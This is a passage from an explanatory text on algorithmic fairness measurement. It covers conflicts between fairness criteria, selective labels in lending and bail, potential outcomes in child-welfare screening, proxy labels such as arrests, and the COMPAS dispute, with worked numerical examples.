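The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, checked on progress a year later. Its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), found that the IRS had cut these audits significantly and introduced a new scoring model, but had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. One IRS trial followed the study's suggestion by looking for doubtful business expenses.

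Cutting the number of audits reduces the gap in percentage points almost automatically, even if the IRS chooses the remaining cases no better than before. To show that its choices had improved, the IRS would have to use newer random audits to repeat the comparison between taxpayers with equal under-reporting. But it now has less capacity for audits. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as the agency lost thousands of staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fall overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

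### Why separation and predictive parity conflict

Suppose that everybody has a true label. Separation and predictive parity can still conflict, for a reason that follows from the earlier formula for precision. Dividing precision by one minus precision gives, for a group with base rate p,

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Separation makes TPR / FPR the same in both groups. If the base rate p differs between the groups, so does p / (1 − p), and precision must therefore differ too, except in trivial cases, such as a classifier that never makes a false positive and so has 100% precision in every group.

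In the lending example, TPR / FPR is 4 in both groups, but p / (1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The right-hand side is therefore 4 in group A and 1 in group B, corresponding to their precisions of 80% and 50%.

The conflict is with full separation, not with equal opportunity. With a better score for group B, the lender might approve only 4 of the 80 people in that group who would default, instead of 16. Precision would rise to 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the true positive rate would still be 80% in both groups. But the false positive rate would be 5% in group B and 20% in group A. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, centered on a conflict of this kind.

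*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a general version for scores. When base rates differ, no score satisfies any two of independence, separation and sufficiency, unless it predicts nothing or predicts perfectly. The reasoning is short if the score is calibrated to equal the chance of a positive outcome.

- **Independence and sufficiency.** The average score in each group equals the base rate. Independence makes the two averages equal, so the base rates would have to be equal as well. No score can meet both criteria.
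- **Separation and sufficiency.** Let m₁ be the average score of people with a positive outcome and m₀ the average score of everyone else. Separation makes both numbers the same in the two groups. Each group's overall average is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and calibration makes this equal to p. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everybody with a positive outcome must score 1 and everybody else 0, which is perfect prediction.
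- **Independence and separation.** For a yes-or-no decision, the selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. It can be equal in groups with different base rates and the same error rates only if TPR = FPR. The decision then has nothing to do with the outcome.

Researchers found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and the best-known modern proofs date from 2017. Smola and Smola add a measure of how severe the conflict is. For a decision with the same error rates in both groups, their result becomes

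gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

when TPR is the larger of the two. The lender's base rates differ by 0.3 and its TPR − FPR is 0.6, which gives the 18-point gap in approval rates. It can narrow this gap only by letting the error rates differ or by making its decisions less accurate. If the base rates differed by only two points, the gap in approval rates would be about one point, and few people would care.

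The theorem in the paper's title is broader. If the two groups' data differ, even with equal base rates, no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair, because some other comparison between the groups will always show a difference. The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because "criterion" here covers almost any comparison of averages, including many that nobody would consider a matter of fairness.

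### Different error rates under one threshold

Error rates can also differ when base rates are equal and the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender has a calibrated score and approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 people at 0.9, 50 at 0.1 | 50 people at 0.6, 50 at 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
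| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |

This is the problem of **infra-marginality**. The lender treats marginal applicants, whose scores are close to the threshold, the same in both groups. But error rates and precision are averages over everyone on one side of the threshold or everyone with the same outcome, including people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group.

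Equalizing the true positive rates can be costly for the lender. To raise group B's true positive rate to 90%, the lender would have to approve about 38 of the 50 people who score 0.4, and most of those 38 would default. Group B's false positive rate would then be about 85%, even further from group A's 10%.

The gap may still be harmful, because scores depend on what the lender knows. Group B's scores may lie near the middle because the lender has little credit history for its members and can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. Better data could then help the lender distinguish between these borrowers and make fewer errors at the same threshold.

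The IRS flag for ineligible children shows how hard it is to distinguish the two explanations. Eligible Black claimants were more likely to be flagged than other eligible claimants, but flags on Black claimants were also more often correct (about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for others, calculated from the study's rounded figures). A single threshold could produce this pattern if ineligible claims were more common among Black claimants, as they were in the random audits. The missing records on fathers could also have contributed. With true labels, researchers can measure the gap in error rates, but to find its cause they must also examine the information used to make the prediction.

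### How many true labels are enough?

Random samples are expensive, and small ones can't detect moderate gaps. For a comparison of true positive rates, what counts is the number of people whose true outcome is positive, including those the system missed. If T₁ and T₂ are the two groups' true positive rates, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [T₁(1 − T₁) + T₂(1 − T₂)] / (T₁ − T₂)²

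The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 80% and 75%, the required number is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 people with a positive outcome in each group. The random sample has to be larger because it also includes people with a negative outcome.

| True positive rates | Positive outcomes needed per group | Sample per group if base rate is 50% | If 20% | If 2% |
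|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 860 | 2,150 | 21,500 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 5,450 | 54,500 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples these numbers. They apply only if the tester knows each person's group. If the tester has only a probability that a person belongs to a group, as in the tax study, a reliable comparison needs more people.

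If one group is small, the tester can sample a larger share of it without distorting the comparison, because each rate is calculated within a group. Selecting people by their score or by the system's decision distorts the comparison unless the tester corrects for this with weights.

A test may find no significant gap because its sample is too small. With 300 positive outcomes in each group and true positive rates of 80% and 75%, the test would miss the gap about seven times out of ten.

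## What if the outcome is known only for the people who were selected?

The IRS checks a random sample of everyone, but few organisations can do this. Lenders don't see the outcomes of people they refuse. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that an employer never measures the performance of the applicants it turned down. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge released the defendant first. Researchers call these outcomes **selective labels** because an earlier decision determined which ones were recorded.

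*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in comparing algorithms with bail judges. If an algorithm would release someone whom the judge kept in jail, the records can't show whether releasing them would have been a mistake. A 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addresses the same problem.

### Why the obvious calculation finds no gap

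A lender can check predictive parity using data on its borrowers alone, but it can't check equal opportunity this way. All borrowers were approved, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate among them are both 100% in each group. The lender therefore appears to satisfy both equal opportunity and separation, however it treated the two groups.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves the result for equal opportunity and simulates its effect on lending software. Each simulated applicant had a credit score from 1 to 10, which rose by one after a repaid loan and fell by one after a default. Three algorithms with a fairness target measured the gap in true positive rates only among approved applicants, where it was always zero, so they had nothing to correct. Their real gaps averaged between 30 and 41 percentage points, similar to the 38 points of an algorithm that only maximized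 profit. When one of the three was given every applicant's true outcome, its gap was 5 points.

The automatic zero appears only when the rule being tested also decided whose outcomes became known. An auditor who tests a new algorithm on old bail records will find some released defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, so the error rates can differ between groups. But these rates still describe only the defendants judges released.

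### What the missing outcomes could be

Without any assumptions, a lender can work out the lowest and highest possible values of a true positive rate. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants in each group and knows the outcomes of those it approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Refused | 400 | 600 |
| Precision | 540/600 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% |
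| True positive rate if no refused applicant would have repaid | 540/540 = 100% | 360/360 = 100% |
| If 50% would have repaid | 540/740 = 73.0% | 360/660 = 54.5% |
| If 80% would have repaid | 540/860 = 62.8% | 360/840 = 42.9% |
| If all would have repaid | 540/940 = 57.4% | 360/960 = 37.5% |

Precision is 90% in both groups, so the lender passes predictive parity. The true positive rate could be from 57.4% to 100% in group A and from 37.5% to 100% in group B. These ranges overlap, so the lender can't tell which group has the higher rate.

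A moderate assumption changes this. If between 50% and 80% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the true positive rate is between 62.8% and 73.0% in group A and between 42.9% and 54.5% in group B. Group A's rate is then about 8 to 30 percentage points higher. The 80% upper limit is plausible if the lender has some skill at spotting bad risks, since 90% of its borrowers repay. The 50% lower limit needs outside evidence, such as whether refused applicants repaid credit from other lenders.

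The lender can also calculate what it would take to overturn the finding. The two true positive rates are equal when refused applicants in group A are 2.25 times as likely to repay as those in group B. If both groups' repayment rates are between 50% and 80%, this ratio can't exceed 1.6. Someone who disputes the finding therefore has to argue that refused applicants in group A were far more likely to repay than those in group B.

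Under the same assumption, either group could have the higher false positive rate, because the rate lies between 23.1% and 42.9% in group A and between 11.8% and 25.0% in group B. The lender fails separation either way, because the true positive rates differ.

### Filling the gaps with predictions

Many analysts prefer a single number to a range, so they use a model to predict the missing outcomes. Suppose that 60% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, but the model predicts 90% for group A and 40% for group B.

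| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 240 of 400 | 360 of 600 |
| Number the model predicts | 360 of 400 | 240 of 600 |
| Real true positive rate | 540/780 = 69.2% | 360/720 = 50% |
| Measured true positive rate | 540/900 = 60% | 360/600 = 60% |

The model's errors hide a gap of 19 points. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* derives the size of this distortion for each group:

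measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × (1 − r × e / s)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refused, e is the predicted repayment rate among refused applicants minus the real one, and s is the share of the whole group with a positive label when the predictions are included. For group A, the formula gives 69.2% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.9), or 60%. An error of a given size distorts the result more in a group with more refusals, because more of that group's labels come from the model.

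A model that learned only from borrowers may well make larger errors about one group than another. Software that adjusts its decisions to shrink the measured gap can also exploit those errors without changing the real gap. Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter is no safer, because it makes every refusal look correct and returns both groups' true positive rates to 100%.

### Testing a new rule on old decisions

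The lender in the example knows its precision only for the rule that produced its records. Suppose it considers a new rule that would approve 500 people in each group. In group A, the 500 are all people it approved before, so it knows the precision exactly. In group B, they are the 400 existing borrowers and 100 people it previously refused. Precision in group B could therefore be anywhere from 72% (360/500), if none of those 100 would repay, to 92% (460/500), if all of them would.

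When outcomes are known only for the people who were selected, a stricter rule is easier to test than a more generous one, and a rule that reaches new customers is the hardest to test. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general, which arises because the data for testing them come from the decisions they are supposed to improve.

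### If similar people would have behaved alike

One common remedy assumes that outcomes are **missing at random** given the features. In lending, this means that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features.

| Group B | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 400 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Irregular income | 600 | 100 | 75 | 75% |

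The lender approved one in six applicants with an irregular income, so each repaid loan in that row represents six people who would repay. Each repaid loan in the other row represents 4/3 people. In total, 75 × 6 + 285 × 4/3 = 830 people in group B would repay. The lender approved 360 of them, so the true positive rate is 43.4%. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting because it divides each known outcome by the chance of seeing it.

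The answer is wrong if loan officers knew something that isn't in the records. They may have met the applicants with irregular incomes and approved only the most convincing. Fewer than 75% of the other 500 would then repay, and the lender's true positive rate would be higher than 43.4%. The lender can't test for this with its own data, because it has no outcomes for those 500 people.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning the lender must have approved some applicants of every kind. If it had never lent to anyone with an irregular income, it would have no repaid loans from such applicants to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant. This could happen when experienced decision-makers always refuse the same kinds of people.

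### Allowing refused applicants to be different

Analysts who doubt that outcomes are missing at random can set a limit on how far the assumption is wrong. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this with a number Γ (gamma):

P(default | refused, X = x) ≤ Γ × P(default | approved, X = x)

If Γ is 2, refused applicants may be up to twice as likely to default as approved applicants with the same features x. In their lending study, Rambachan and colleagues also assume that refused applicants are at least as likely to default as comparable approved applicants. Setting Γ to 1 is then the same as assuming that outcomes are missing at random, and larger values give wider bounds. The method can bound true and false positive rates, precision and calibration.

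They applied it to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. Only about a third led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after getting a better one elsewhere. Of these loans, 2% defaulted within five months. The researchers used the loans to build a credit score and compared its errors for people above and below the median income.

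The reported mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.169 for borrowers on lower incomes and 0.136 for those on higher incomes. The bounds for all applicants rule out equal errors until Γ reaches 1.69, which means that for the errors to be equal, applicants without a loan would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as borrowers with the same features.

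This tests how robust the gap is to missing labels, but not whether the gap is unfair. Squared errors tend to be larger in a group with more defaults, even if the score works equally well there. (The published figures appear to be square roots of mean squared errors, since predicting no risk for anyone would give a mean squared error of only about 0.02.) Among borrowers, the score ranked people about equally well in both income groups. The chance that it rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was 61.6% for lower-income borrowers and 60.3% for higher-income ones.

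The choice of Γ also affects who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that allows for default rates up to twice as high among applicants without a loan. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

Sometimes an organisation needs to know only whether it could be doing better, not the size of a gap. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness-accuracy frontier. A rule is on this frontier if no other rule improves accuracy for one group, or fairness, without worsening another of these. For one result, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates, and need no assumption about how the outcomes went missing.

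For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and each contains 100 people with the same credit profile. In each group, loan officers approved 90 of these people, and 85 repaid. At least 85 of the 100 would therefore repay, whatever the other 10 would have done. An algorithm that refuses everyone with this profile makes at least 85 mistakes per group, while one that approves them all makes at most 15. Approving them adds 100 loans in each group, so the gap in selection rates stays the same.

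Liu and colleagues give a general test for whether such an improvement exists and a way to construct it. They measure fairness by independence, which does not require labels, so their result is less useful for separation or equal opportunity. For other measures of fairness, they assume that outcomes are missing at random. They are still developing the software and the first applications to real data.

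### Approving some people at random

A lender can get some of the missing labels by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 100 of the 600 refused applicants in group B and 70 of them repay. This suggests that about 420 of the 600 would have repaid, so the original rule's true positive rate is roughly 360/780, or 46%. The 70% repayment rate has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true positive rate is probably between 43% and 50%. The lender doesn't need to assume anything about loan officers' private knowledge to make this estimate.

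The cost is 30 bad loans out of 100. If a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, the net loss on all 100 equals the profit on 110 good loans. The 30 people who default also end up with worse credit records.

Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to experiment. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 policy by Kilbertus and co-authors that approves the applicants who look worthwhile and gives the others a chance of approval. In their own simulations, Lee and colleagues concentrate the random approvals on borderline applicants, including those whose predicted repayment rate has a margin of error that includes the lender's threshold. They report that this can improve fairness measures without reducing the lender's overall benefit. But a lender learns little about people far below the threshold from random approvals near it, and the true positive rate depends on those people too.

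*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes an algorithm that approves more people when its predictions about refused applicants are unreliable. In the simulation described earlier, this reduced the average gap in true positive rates to 3 points. The simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money and averaged 1,246, compared with 1,625 under the algorithm designed only to maximize profit. A more cautious version, which refused anyone whose chance of approval would have been below 25%, averaged 1,326 with a gap of 5 points.

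Random approval also means two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. Lee and colleagues warn that this could break non-discrimination law in some countries, and that customers may not accept a lottery as fair. They doubt that such experiments are justifiable in some areas, including criminal justice and employment. Learning can also be slow. In the study by Kilbertus and co-authors, policies that experimented took until the fiftieth round of decisions to overtake the one that never experimented.

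### Judges who release more people than others

Courts sometimes create a similar experiment by accident. In New York City, a rota assigns judges to bail hearings by shift, so among people arrested at the same time and place, who gets a strict judge and who gets a lenient one is close to random. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used these differences in leniency to show that an algorithm could be more accurate than judges and also reduce racial disparities.

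Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use the assignment of defendants to judges by rota to estimate an algorithm's error rates by race. They start from an imaginary judge who releases everybody. The rota would send this judge a typical set of defendants, so the rate of misconduct among them would match the rate for all defendants. Misconduct here means failing to appear in court or being rearrested. Rearrest is a flawed measure of crime, and correcting for selection doesn't fix that flaw.

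Some judges release 85% or more of defendants, but none releases everyone. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. Suppose the misconduct rate is 28% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 31% for those who release 80% and 34% for those who release 90%. A straight line then predicts 37% for a judge who releases everyone.

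Two numbers of this kind are enough for each race. Let μ be the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and let ρ be the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. If q is the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release, which requires no outcomes, then

release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among people who would not = (q − ρ) / (1 − μ)

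The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm did not use race, and the researchers set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released (μ), and that 22.6% and 21.3% would be released by the algorithm and commit misconduct (ρ). Among people who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would therefore release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Averaged over everyone, it would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same true outcome.

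Among people who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap was statistically clear only when the algorithm released few defendants. Release is the positive decision here, so equal opportunity concerns only these people. At ordinary release rates, a test of equal opportunity could have missed a clear violation of separation.

When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants and made no correction, the estimated gap was 1.2 points smaller than with a correction, so selective labels distorted this comparison little. This is somewhat reassuring for auditors of bail algorithms in New York, where judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, but less so for a bank that has outcomes for only a third of its applicants.

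### Removing the gap from a risk score

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull built a fairer risk score. They started with a conventional model, trained only on released defendants, that predicts misconduct from 12 facts about the current charge and the defendant's record, but not race. They used differences in judges' release rates to correct for selection and found that Black defendants received risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same true outcome.

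The gap arose because the model's inputs differed by race even among people who would behave the same way. Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction, for example, and the model treated such a conviction as a sign of risk. The researchers adjusted each input as follows:

adjusted input = original input − h × B

where B is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and h is the average racial difference in that input among defendants with the same true outcome. If h were 0.05 for felony convictions, a Black defendant with a conviction would count as 0.95 and one without as −0.05. Calculating h requires the outcomes of detained defendants, and the trend across judges supplies the necessary averages.

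A model built on the adjusted inputs had no remaining racial gap of this kind, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits came from different steps. Correcting for selection alone cut the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap but raised the error slightly. A court that already had an accurate model for all defendants would therefore lose a little accuracy by removing the gap.

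The method depends on judges affecting misconduct only through the decision to release. If lenient judges also set easier conditions, and those conditions changed how defendants behaved, the trend would reflect both effects. It also depends on the trend continuing in the same way up to a release rate of 100%. Arnold and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar results. The adjusted score also uses each defendant's race, so its legality under American discrimination law is unclear.

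Rambachan and colleagues show how to use random assignment without extrapolating a trend. In the illustration above, judges who release 90% of defendants see misconduct among 34% of those released, which is 30.6% of all their cases. The other 10% of cases could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the misconduct rate for all defendants lies between 30.6% and 40.6%. This range is less precise than the 37% estimate, but it doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the trend.

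### When the decision changes the outcome

Labels can mislead even when everyone has one. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) imagine teachers who offer tutoring to students whom a model predicts will fail an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 20 boys and 20 girls, and the model flags exactly those who would fail without tutoring.

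| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 10 | 10 |
| Would fail without tutoring | 10 | 10 |
| Failed the exam | 0 | 10 |
| False positive rate from exam results | 10/20 = 50% | 0/10 = 0% |
| False positive rate without tutoring | 0/10 = 0% | 0/10 = 0% |

The exam results make a perfect model look biased against boys, because each boy who passed because of tutoring counts as a false alarm. This could also happen if both sexes attended but the tutor was only good at teaching boys.

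Coston and colleagues therefore define error rates using **potential outcomes**, the outcomes that a person would have under each possible decision. Let Y⁰ be the outcome without the intervention, with 1 meaning the bad result. The rates become

true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1)

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0)

This definition changes only the intervention and keeps the person's group the same, so it differs from counterfactual fairness despite the similar vocabulary. It suits services that want to help the people at greatest risk. A service that wants to help those who would benefit most also needs to know the outcome with the intervention.

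Nobody can observe Y⁰ for someone who received the intervention, so it has to be estimated. Coston and colleagues combine a model m(X) of the outcome without the intervention with a model π(X) of the chance of receiving it:

estimated share with Y⁰ = 1 = average of m(X) + (1 − T) / (1 − π(X)) × (Y − m(X))

where T is 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for everyone else. For people with T = 1, the formula uses the prediction alone. For the others, it adds a weighted correction for the prediction's error. This estimator is "doubly robust", which means that in large samples it gives the right answer if either model is right. It still requires overlap, and the records must contain everything that influenced both the intervention and the outcome.

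The researchers applied this approach to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether someone reported the child again within six months. The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that staff had not investigated, so that the second would predict the risk without an investigation.

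Judged by the recorded outcomes, the model that learned from all the calls looked better than the model of risk without investigation. The second model appeared to be poorly calibrated by race because staff had investigated a larger share of the calls about Black families, and investigation had reduced the risk of another report. Judged by estimated potential outcomes, the model of risk without investigation was well calibrated for Black and white families, while the model that learned from all the calls underestimated the risk for both.

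Those estimates rest on an untestable assumption, so the researchers also looked at children whom social workers later removed from their homes. If each model chose half of all calls for investigation, the one that learned from all the calls would miss nearly 50% of these children, and the other would miss 27%. Removal is itself a decision by social workers, but it differs from the outcome the models learned to predict.

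Coston and colleagues prove that equality measured on recorded outcomes implies equality on potential outcomes only if certain differences between the groups cancel out exactly. Research on child welfare suggests that one racial group can face more intervention than another at the same level of risk, which makes exact cancellation unlikely. In Coston and colleagues' experiments, methods that equalised the groups on recorded outcomes widened the gap in potential outcomes.

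## What if the recorded label is a stand-in for what matters?

A mistaken label is harder to notice than a missing one. When a lender refuses an applicant, its records have a blank where the repayment history would be, so an analyst can see that the label is missing. But if the police never identify a burglar, the arrest file has a 0 for that person, just as it does for someone who committed no crime.

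Many mistakes of this kind come from **proxy labels**, recorded quantities that stand in for the outcome of interest. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records contain arrests. Employers want to hire good workers, but they have managers' performance reviews on file. The child welfare models in Allegheny County predicted whether someone would report a child again, not whether the child would come to harm. Makhlouf and colleagues note that people there call the hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white families. The label is biased if families with the same problems have different chances of being reported, but the difference in call rates doesn't prove this, because the families' circumstances may differ too.

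### Does the record measure what its name suggests?

How well a recorded label measures what matters is a question of **construct validity**, a concept from the social sciences that *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to algorithms. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers measure the construct.

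Errors in a recorded label can differ between groups, even for something as simple as height. This is called label bias. When someone measures a person many times with a ruler, the small errors average out. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so collecting more profiles would not correct a comparison between the sexes.

Validity is separate from reliability, which means getting the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe an unreliable statistical model that scored a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An arrest database is very reliable, since it returns the same result every time, but it may still be a poor measure of crime.

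Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 in a year does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests omit unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
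| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Health costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted needs should be about equally ill |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | A measure of social status should fit what researchers know about status |
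| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Choosing patients by cost can give less help to those who already get less care |

Agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other tools that predict arrests, but all of these tools would share the flaw of using arrests to stand in for crime. A useful comparison needs a measure whose errors have a different source, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they have committed.

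### What unrecorded offences do to each criterion

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people commit an offence within two years. A risk tool flags 240 of those 400 as high risk, along with 120 of the 600 who commit no offence. Research on risk scores usually codes the bad outcome as positive, so the true positive rate is the share of offenders the tool flags. The false positive rate, which matters most to an innocent person, is the share of non-offenders it flags.

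Now suppose that the police never record 100 of the 400 offenders. The effect depends on whom they miss.

| | Truth | Police miss a quarter of offenders, flagged or not | All 100 missed offenders were unflagged | All 100 missed offenders were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as offenders, flagged | 240 | 180 | 240 | 140 |
| Recorded as offenders, not flagged | 160 | 120 | 60 | 160 |
| Not recorded as offenders, flagged | 120 | 180 | 120 | 220 |
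| Not recorded as offenders, not flagged | 480 | 520 | 580 | 480 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 180/300 = 60% | 240/300 = 80% | 140/300 = 46.7% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 180/700 = 25.7% | 120/700 = 17.1% | 220/700 = 31.4% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 180/360 = 50% | 240/360 = 66.7% | 140/360 = 38.9% |

If the police miss a quarter of offenders regardless of the tool's prediction, the true positive rate stays at 60%, because flagged and unflagged offenders disappear from the records in the same proportion. But 60 correct flags now look like false alarms, which raises the false positive rate and lowers precision. If u is the share of offenders the police miss and p is the real base rate, then

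measured true positive rate = TPR

measured precision = precision × (1 − u)

measured false positive rate = [FPR × (1 − p) + TPR × u × p] / [(1 − p) + u × p]

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people both have the true figures in the table, but the police record every offender in group A and miss a quarter of those in group B. The tool treats the groups identically, so it satisfies every group criterion on the true labels. On the recorded labels, its true positive rates are equal, but its false positive rate is 5.7 percentage points higher in group B and its precision is 16.7 points lower. A score would also look miscalibrated, because the recorded offence rate at every score would be a quarter lower in group B than in group A. An official who lowered group B's scores in response would create a real disparity between the groups.

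The pattern is different if the tool affects whom the police catch. If officers watch flagged people closely and ignore the rest, all the missed offenders may be people the tool didn't flag. Measured precision is then correct, but the true positive rate appears to be 80% when it is actually 60%. So which criterion can be measured correctly depends on how the errors arise, and we can't tell from the records alone which column of the table applies.

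Wrongful arrests have a different effect. Suppose the police catch all 400 offenders but also arrest 60 of the 600 innocent people, regardless of whether the tool flagged them. The false positive rate stays at 20% (108/540), while the true positive rate falls to 54.8% (252/460) and precision rises to 70% (252/360).

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in several American states have used COMPAS scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against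 Black defendants.

The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), and several researchers replied that unequal error rates are the wrong test. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, the police rearrested about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, so precision was similar. The score was also calibrated. Because the police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants overall, no score that made mistakes could satisfy both separation and predictive parity.

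Both sides calculated their numbers from arrests. The documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Buyl and De Bie object that nobody can measure fairness in this setting without the ground truth. This is true of exact measurement, but researchers can still put limits on the real error rates by making assumptions about how arrests differ from offences.

### From arrests to offences

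Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out those limits. They first review the evidence that arrests are a biased record of crime, and this evidence varies by offence. For violent crimes, the limited research available suggests that unequal policing is not a major cause of racial differences in arrests. For drug crimes, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

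The analysis makes two assumptions to keep the formulas short, though Fogliato and colleagues call both implausible. The first is that some offenders escape arrest but the police never arrest an innocent person. The second is that the records for Black defendants are complete, so the only "hidden reoffenders" are white. A supplement shows how to drop the second assumption. If it is kept, the number of hidden reoffenders can be read as the extra under-recording among white defendants.

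Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the recorded shares of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives among white defendants, and let α (alpha) be the share of all white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, or one minus the true positive rate. As long as α is no larger than FP or TN,

(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ real false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

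FN / (TP + FN + α) ≤ real false negative rate ≤ (FN + α) / (TP + FN + α)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ real precision ≤ (TP + α) / (TP + FP)

The extremes occur when the tool flagged all or none of the hidden reoffenders. If it flagged them all, each moves from the false positives to the true positives, which gives the lowest possible false positive rate and the highest possible precision.

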